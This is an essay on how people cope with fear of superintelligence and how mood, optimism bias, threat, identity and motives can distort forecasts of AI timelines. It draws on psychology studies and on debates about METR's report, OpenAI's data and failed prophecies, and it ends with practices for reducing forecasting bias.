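Journalists often ask the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected superintelligence to kill everyone, how he copes. He gives three answers in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. First, he thinks going mad as the world ends is a cliché, and as an author he refuses to write himself that way. Second, he refuses to make the end of the world a story about his own feelings. Third, he decides to stay sane, which he does by never telling himself that he is bound to break down under some future stress. He says this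 is different from believing something false because it is useful. For example, he sometimes gets out of bed by picturing himself getting up and letting the image become an action, but he treats the image as a plan rather than a prediction.

He doubts that the methods will work for more than a few other people. His most useful claim may be that some bad reactions happen partly because people expect them. He doesn't extend this to all suffering, and says that someone whose brain is short of a neurotransmitter will probably get more from medication than from clearer thinking.

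One reader objected that the advice covers only what not to do. People whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a world that outlasts them may not know what a sane response would be. Someone replied in the comments that staying still and dying quietly is already better than going crazy, and that anyone who thinks of something better can do that instead. Most people can easily do better by looking for plans that make sense whether superintelligence comes early or late.

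| Plan | If superintelligence comes in two years | If it takes twenty |
|---|---|---|
| See more of family and friends | Time well spent | Time well spent |
| Keep saving for retirement | A little less to spend | Money you need |
| Spend the retirement fund | A little more comfort | Poverty in old age |
| Drop out halfway through a degree | A year or so of freedom | No qualification |

The number matters for some of these choices, but often less than people feel it should. Suppose $10,000 would do Clara three times as much good in old age as it would now, but no good if superintelligence arrives before then. She should save the money as long as she puts the chance of that early arrival below two thirds. If her estimate rises from 20% to 50%, the change could upset her for days, but she should still save.

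People in the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028* disagreed about how hard to work. One, who had burned out, thought most people should take it easier now and sprint when the end is clearly near. Another had worked at about the same pace since 2015 and expected to keep that pace if the forecast date moved five years earlier or fifteen years later. A steady pace has the advantage that it doesn't need changing after every forecast. A third commenter warned that apocalyptic belief can become an excuse to neglect smaller, solvable problems, such as unpaid bills.

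*a defence of slowness at the end of the world* defends continuing ordinary life as dignified, since there is no shame in being in the middle of something when disaster comes. It also cites Spencer Greenberg, who runs the website Clearer Thinking, on the danger of believing you have only one option. His warning applies to anyone who thinks they must either save the world within a year or despair.

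Therapy for anxiety often helps people learn that what they fear is unlikely or harmless. That works less well when a fear is realistic, but clinicians have experience treating such fears in people who have had cancer and are afraid it will return. The treatments aim to reduce the time patients spend checking and ruminating, and to help them do what they value while the risk remains. A 2019 meta-analysis by Nina Tauber and colleagues combined 23 controlled trials of psychological treatments and found an average benefit of 0.33 standard deviations, most of which lasted after treatment ended. The average treated patient was less afraid than about 63% of those who didn't get the treatment.

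Gary Rodin and colleagues tested a short course of therapy in 305 people with advanced cancer. In the sessions, patients talked about their relationships, sense of purpose and fear of dying. They were less depressed than patients who received only usual care, by 0.23 standard deviations after three months and 0.29 after six. These effects are small, and nobody has run an equivalent trial for fear of superintelligence. But the therapy helped without therapists having to persuade patients that their prognosis was wrong, and that prognosis was far more certain than any forecast about AI.

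## Do mood and identity distort the forecast?

AI forecasters have no equivalent of a cancer scan, which shows the same thing however afraid the patient is. They have to judge the evidence while hopeful or afraid themselves, so a feeling that began as a reaction to the forecast can end up changing it. Wanting to agree with their friends or their own past statements can change it too. Psychologists have studied such effects for over forty years, but apparently never in people who forecast AI.

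### Fear, anger and risk

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had students read a newspaper-style story about somebody's death and then estimate how many Americans die each year from various causes. Students who had read a sad story gave higher estimates, and a story about a death from leukaemia raised estimates for unrelated causes about as much as for cancer. A cheerful story lowered estimates for all causes. The students therefore seem to have been reporting their mood rather than anything they had learned from the story.

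Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that unpleasant moods can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Fearful people tend to feel uncertain and powerless, while angry people tend to feel sure of themselves and in control. In a study of 97 students, published in 2000, the more fearful students gave higher estimates of deaths and the angrier students gave lower ones. This could have reflected other differences between fearful and angry people, so Lerner and other colleagues ran an experiment with 973 Americans soon after the attacks of September 2001. They used news stories and writing tasks to make some participants more afraid and others angrier. Fear raised participants' estimates of the risk from terrorism, and anger lowered them.

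A reader frightened by METR's report on Anthropic might therefore overestimate the danger, while a reader furious with Anthropic might underestimate it. But these experiments concern how likely a harm is, not when something will happen, so mood may affect a person's probability of doom much more than their timeline.

### Good news, bad news and a statistical trap

People may also treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked 19 volunteers how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as burglary or cancer. After each answer they saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. They changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their first answer than when it was higher. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (2022) raises the possibility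 that healthy people are generally too optimistic, and that depression is partly a loss of this optimism.

Critics think much of this is an artefact. Suppose a student believes her risk of burglary is about 25%, but is unsure enough that each time she is asked, she is equally likely to write 15%, 25% or 35%. She is then told that the official figure is 30%. If she wrote 35%, this is good news, and her next answer will on average be 25%, a fall of 10 points. If she wrote 15% or 25%, it is bad news. Those answers average 20%, so her next one will on average be 5 points higher. She seems to respond twice as strongly to good news as to bad, even though she ignored the official figure.

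*The need to control for regression to the mean* (2015) reports a check in which fifteen people estimated the same 80 risks twice, half an hour apart, without seeing any official figures. Their estimates still seemed to change more for events where the figures would have been good news (p = 0.061, just short of the usual threshold for significance). In 2016 Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues showed that simulated people who follow Bayes' rule perfectly can also appear optimistic in this task. When the events were pleasant ones instead of misfortunes, the same method made real people appear pessimistic.

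Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics' methods were flawed, and reported the bias for both pleasant and unpleasant events. They also found that people followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad. If the bias were only an artefact, we might also expect it for events people feel neutral about. One group reported this in 2022, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) reports a failed replication. The bias is probably real for personal risks, though smaller than the raw figures suggest.

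AI timelines differ from personal risks because they are about the world. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked people about risks in the population as well as their own. The tendency to update more on good news than bad was robust for people's own risks, but for population risks their prior beliefs could explain it. A forecaster might therefore be quite fair about when superintelligence will arrive and still be too optimistic about their own chances of surviving it.

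### What happens under threat

The bias may also disappear when people are frightened, which matters for a month like November 2026. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, told 19 people that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges at the end of the session. They showed them the room where the panel would sit and gave them six hard sums to do in 30 seconds. Another 16 people expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge, and got easy sums. Everybody then did the task with 40 misfortunes. Only the calm group took in good news better than bad. The researchers found a similar pattern in firefighters on duty, whose anxiety varied naturally.

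The speech had nothing to do with burglary or card fraud, so the threat seems to have changed how people handled bad news in general. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021), participants judged whether they were seeing more phones or more televisions, and one of the two answers was undesirable. Threatened participants needed weaker evidence than the others to reach the undesirable answer, but the threat did not change how much they needed for the desirable one. A frightened person might therefore give bad news more than its fair weight and be too quick to believe the worst.

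The best evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* (2024) reports that 388 people living through a mandatory COVID quarantine took in good and bad news equally, but that those who were anxious by temperament kept the usual bias toward good news. How anxious people felt at the time made no difference, whereas in Garrett and colleagues' experiments, people who felt more anxious took in bad news better.

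Imagine someone who dreads superintelligence and reads METR's report. The experiments suggest almost every possible reaction.

| Research | What the reader might do |
|---|---|
| Johnson and Tversky | Overestimate the danger, as they might after any upsetting news |
| Lerner and Keltner | Overestimate it if the report frightens them, underestimate it if it makes them angry |
| Sharot and colleagues | Move too little, because an earlier date is bad news |
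| Garrett and colleagues | Move about the right amount, if they were already anxious |
| The phones and televisions task | Move too far, if they were already anxious |

For an investor or a patient hoping for a cure, an earlier date may be good news, in which case Sharot's result implies that they would readily revise their forecasts toward it. With so many predictions available, one can explain any revision by emotion after the fact. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would measure forecasters' moods first and then show them all the same evidence, some pointing to early dates and some to late ones.

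### The type of guy who believes it

In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options* (2026), Andy Masley, a writer in Washington, describes how his self-image pulls on his forecast. He describes himself as upbeat, pro-market and pro-technology, and notices that he is drawn to the view that AI will make the world wonderfully strange without endangering anyone's survival, because such a person would think so. When he walks past his local bookshop, AI risk feels shallow and abstract by comparison. He compares himself to someone filling a plate at a buffet, and thinks the same impulse would have made him play down both World Wars before they began.

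He has resisted it before. In early 2020, when he was a teacher, he began telling his pupils to take their things home every day because the school would soon close. It closed about a week and a half later. Most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea when he began, but he writes that the trend had become so obvious that he couldn't extend it without seeing schools close. This is encouraging, but it may not help much with AI, where people who look at the same trend can reasonably extend it in different ways. Other people have the opposite taste. They will find short timelines attractive because they would love to have been the teacher who saw the closures coming, which is just as bad a reason.

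The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective reasoning" for a stronger version of this. An ordinary voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on the law, but the wrong opinion can lose them friends. They can therefore benefit from judging evidence by whether their group would like it.

Kahan and colleagues tested this in a study of 1,111 American adults. Some saw figures on a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% improved with the cream, compared with 84% without it, but the cream looks good until one works out these percentages. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect on crime of banning concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually did well on the skin cream problem, but they did well on the gun problem mainly when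 the right answer suited their politics. Kahan concluded that skill with numbers can make people better at defending their side.

If that were true of AI, the most technically able forecasters would be the most polarised, but this part of the result has held up least well in replications. Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand in 2023, did not find that numerate people were more biased by politics than others. Kahan and Ellen Peters had disputed an earlier failure to replicate it. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook have also pointed out a problem with the design, which is that members of different parties usually start with different beliefs about the facts as well as different loyalties. Somebody who has read ten studies in favour of gun control is right to look harder at an eleventh that contradicts them, and anybody who doubts METR's report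 because of what they already knew can make a similar defence.

A reputation does not always stop people from changing their forecasts. In early 2022 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, offered bets to people with short timelines, and came to feel that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy". That December, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he moved his forecast substantially earlier. After ChatGPT, he believed that language models could reason over many steps more easily than he had thought. He had also underestimated how much companies would spend on training, and now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

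His new median for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or something equally momentous happens, was 2047. That was still ten years later than the 2037 median from a model he had built, but he was allowing for deliberate delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong. Without those allowances, he would have leaned weakly towards a date before 2039, close to the model's median.

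Two details complicate the case. Barnett wrote that he should perhaps have trusted another of his own models, which had forecast human-level language models by 2030. So he had discounted good evidence that he had produced himself, though he blames ignorance rather than loyalty to a position. He also said that almost everyone else was moving their forecasts earlier, and he counted this as a reason to move his own even after adjusting for a bandwagon effect, so a person can abandon an earlier position and still be influenced by other people's views.

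### Everybody has a motive

Staff at AI companies often own shares that rise in value if people expect superintelligence soon, and it is pleasant to think one's work will change history. But few of them want to believe they are building something that could kill their children, which gives them a motive to think superintelligence is far off or safe. Investors also profit when others expect fast progress if they own AI shares, or when others doubt it if they have bet against those shares.

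Safety researchers and campaigners get more money and attention when the danger seems close, and many have given up other careers because of that danger. Most of them would also very much like to be wrong. Sceptics who have called AI a bubble in print would have to take it back if they changed their minds, though a convert can find a large audience, as Bregman did.

The AI Futures Project had an obvious stake in the year 2027. When Lifland and colleagues published their new forecasts in November, they said in the post's title that the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 "After All". It would be natural for them to enjoy being right. But in 2025, when its scenario was already famous, the group had moved its forecast to later dates, and the change brought embarrassing headlines. People who were mainly protecting a brand would have found that hard to do.

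A forecaster's motive doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. If a company would announce that superintelligence is near regardless of what it knew, the announcement shouldn't change readers' probability. They should lower it only if the company is *more* likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Motives are more useful for deciding what to check, because someone with a stake in the forecast may present true evidence and leave out the rest.

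In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that supporters of the superintelligence view include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records, so they can't be dismissed as charlatans, however convenient that would be. Their standing doesn't make them right, but it does mean that sceptics have to answer their arguments.

### Do people move only towards early dates?

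In November, Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" because people revise their forecasts quickly when evidence suggests that superintelligence is near and slowly when it suggests the opposite. This complaint is separate from his technical objections to the report, since people could react lopsidedly even to sound evidence.

Also in November, OpenAI published data on its own research, and Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argued that the data should move people away from METR's conclusions. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens (the units in which companies measure AI use) as in July and changing roughly eight times as many lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one would expect a large effect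 at OpenAI too, unless the two companies work very differently.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a research task AI can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Figures from the *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times either. If task length doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed earlier in the year, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of only 20 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. This seems the more important half of his argument, because the delay will be longer if the slower growth continues.

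Suppose Clara, who went from 20% to 50% after one company's report, thinks a rival's disappointing data were half as likely if superintelligence is near as if it isn't. She should then drop to 33%. If she drops only to 48% because the rival "is probably just behind", she may be biased, unless she can explain why the data were nearly as likely either way. She can check for bias by imagining that the two reports had come out in the opposite order, since under Bayes' rule she should end at 33% in both cases.

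The comparison has to use odds. Evidence that doubles Clara's odds takes her from 20% to 33%, a rise of 13 points. Equally strong evidence in the other direction takes her from 20% to 11%, a fall of only 9. Someone who compared the two changes in percentage points would wrongly conclude that she was biased.

A bias can be hard to notice and still distort a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% for an early date, then sees ten small items of evidence in favour, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and ten equally strong items against. They should cancel out and leave her at 20%. If she instead needs two unfavourable items to cancel one favourable item, she ends at 38%.

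There are good replies to Tadepalli. In 2025, many of the same people moved their forecasts to later dates, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who explained in an August post for Redwood Research why very fast progress had become less likely. The evidence in November also differed in strength, because METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, while outsiders had to interpret OpenAI's figures without such access.

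Some people also separated what the report supported from what it didn't. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thought the report ruled out the view that a shortage of compute would already have stopped AI from speeding up research, but not the view that a shortage might begin to matter later, which he had always considered more plausible. Someone who was simply carried away would probably have raised both estimates by a similar amount.

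Tadepalli may still be right about the wider crowd. People who make a frightening update are more likely to post about it than people who go from 30% to 25%, so social media would look lopsided even if everyone were reasoning well. Settling this would require forecasts from the same people before and after both METR's report and OpenAI's, along with what they had expected such reports to show.

### A tone that always seems to rise

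*Consider chilling out in 2028* is a 2025 post by a long-standing member of the rationalist forum LessWrong who writes as Valentine. Valentine suspects that talk of AI doom works like a Shepard tone, a repeating loop of sound that seems to rise in pitch forever, so that disaster is always just around the corner and always more alarming than last year.

Valentine's parents had lived through warnings of unbreathable air and population collapse, and his father thought that people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine guesses that some people carry a very early emotional injury. When they describe how doomed everyone is, other people agree, but this doesn't give them the comfort they need, so they have to describe it in worse terms. He stresses that he isn't sure of this, and that the danger from AI can be real even if some people are using it to express something else.

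He proposed a "collective stop loss order", named after an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls too far. Under it, if the start of 2028 felt much like mid-2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Fear helps people escape immediate danger, but it is a poor way to live with a danger that develops over decades. He also worried that two decades of frightening people into action had exhausted them and made it easier to justify bad behaviour.

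Commenters objected that the date was a bad test. Most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an ordinary 2028 would be only weak evidence against their forecasts. It would also reveal little about how dangerous superintelligence would be when it arrived. Valentine accepted that he hadn't engaged with people's forecasts. But he wanted to know what they would expect to see if distress were driving the talk of doom, and nobody gave him a very good answer.

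The forecasts are partial evidence that people aren't just repeating the same conversation. If they were, the predicted date should keep moving away as they approached it. Cotra's median was about 30 years away in 2020, 18 in 2022, 13 in late 2023 and perhaps six in early 2026. Her milestones varied, but the wait has shrunk much faster than the passing years alone would explain. Meanwhile, AI has passed tests that don't depend on anyone's mood, such as solving famous problems in mathematics. Neither fact shows that people's level of distress is right, since the tone of a conversation can be hysterical even when the dates in it are reasonable.

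### When the date passes

If 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people will expect those who predicted it to defend their belief even more strongly. This expectation owes a lot to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts, to ease the discomfort of having been wrong.

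In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly (not the philosopher who wrote on disagreement) published a study of Festinger's newly opened papers, which contradict this account. The group had tried to win converts well before the date. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The observers had also interfered. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, later admitting that he had helped bring about the climax. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

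Other cases had already raised doubts. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group, more than a hundred of whom had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They kept their faith when they came out but made no effort to convert outsiders. Groups that survive a failed prophecy are also easier to find and study than groups that dissolve, so believers probably keep their faith less often than the published studies suggest.

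Most AI forecasters also differ from Martin in giving probabilities. Dean Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes* (a different Valentine), gives a 20% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive by the end of 2027. He writes that if it doesn't, this won't "discredit" the people who thought it might. That is mostly right, but they should lose some credit. Suppose a reader thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 50%, as some forecasters believe, or 10%. The reader's probability that the forecasters who said 50% are right should fall from 50% to 36% if the date passes without such an AI, and rise to 83% if one arrives by then.

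Martin's excuse is the part of the story that most deserves AI forecasters' attention. The 2028 post pointed out that if *AI 2027* failed, people could claim that its warnings had changed the outcome, and carry on as before. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is a sensible condition but could also be used to excuse a failed forecast. The forecasters could prevent this by stating beforehand how large a slowdown would have to be to count, and who would judge whether it had happened.

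### Practices that might help

Writing predictions down has the clearest justification, because people misremember what they expected. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A dated, written number prevents this error. Forecasters can still start with a biased number, but the record lets them find that out later, as Cotra and Todd did when they graded themselves.

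This works much better when two people do it together, as the comments on Barnett's post show. A reader who thought AGI was very far off went through Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years up to 2026 and marked where he disagreed. He did not expect AI to do any task on its own in 2024, and complained that he couldn't get AI to order him a USB stick. Kokotajlo expected that to work by 2024, and said that if 2026 looked roughly like his story, he would say AGI was very near. In January 2025, OpenAI released an agent that could shop online, so Kokotajlo was slightly early and his critic was much too pessimistic.

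It is harder to name what would change your mind about catastrophe than about everyday matters. The sceptics and worried experts brought together by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that answering even their best question would close very little of the gap between them. Trying to name such evidence can still show people that they can't think of anything that would change their minds.

Bets make people more honest, but not necessarily more accurate. When John Bullock and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by more than half. Much of the gap had apparently come from people giving answers that favored their party rather than answers they believed. Ned Augenblick and colleagues studied followers of the preacher Harold Camping before the day in May 2011 on which they expected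 the world to end. Nearly all preferred $5 at once to as much as $500 four weeks later, after the date. Their belief was sincere but wrong. A bet also gives the bettor a new stake in one answer, though Barnett changed his mind after betting.

Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewing a forecast on fixed dates reduces bias. Forecasters who updated often were more accurate in tournaments, but they weren't following a schedule. The argument for fixed dates comes from the experiments on threat. If unrelated anxiety changes how people weigh bad news, someone who revises only on frightening days will weigh the news differently than they usually would. They could instead note the news when it arrives and revise the forecast at the end of the month, unless they have to make a decision sooner.

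Training helps somewhat. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that one session of a computer game about cognitive biases reduced players' biases by about a third immediately, and that the reduction was still about a quarter two months later. The tests resembled what the game had taught, so the benefit for a real forecast may be smaller. Brief training also improved the accuracy of the tournament forecasters who received it, but on questions that could be settled much sooner than this one.

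The easiest remedy may be to imagine the same evidence pointing the other way. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite conclusions. People normally find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. Asking participants to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but the bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. A reader of METR's report could ask whether they would have trusted eleven weeks of work and a heavily redacted document if METR had concluded that AI was hardly speeding up research.
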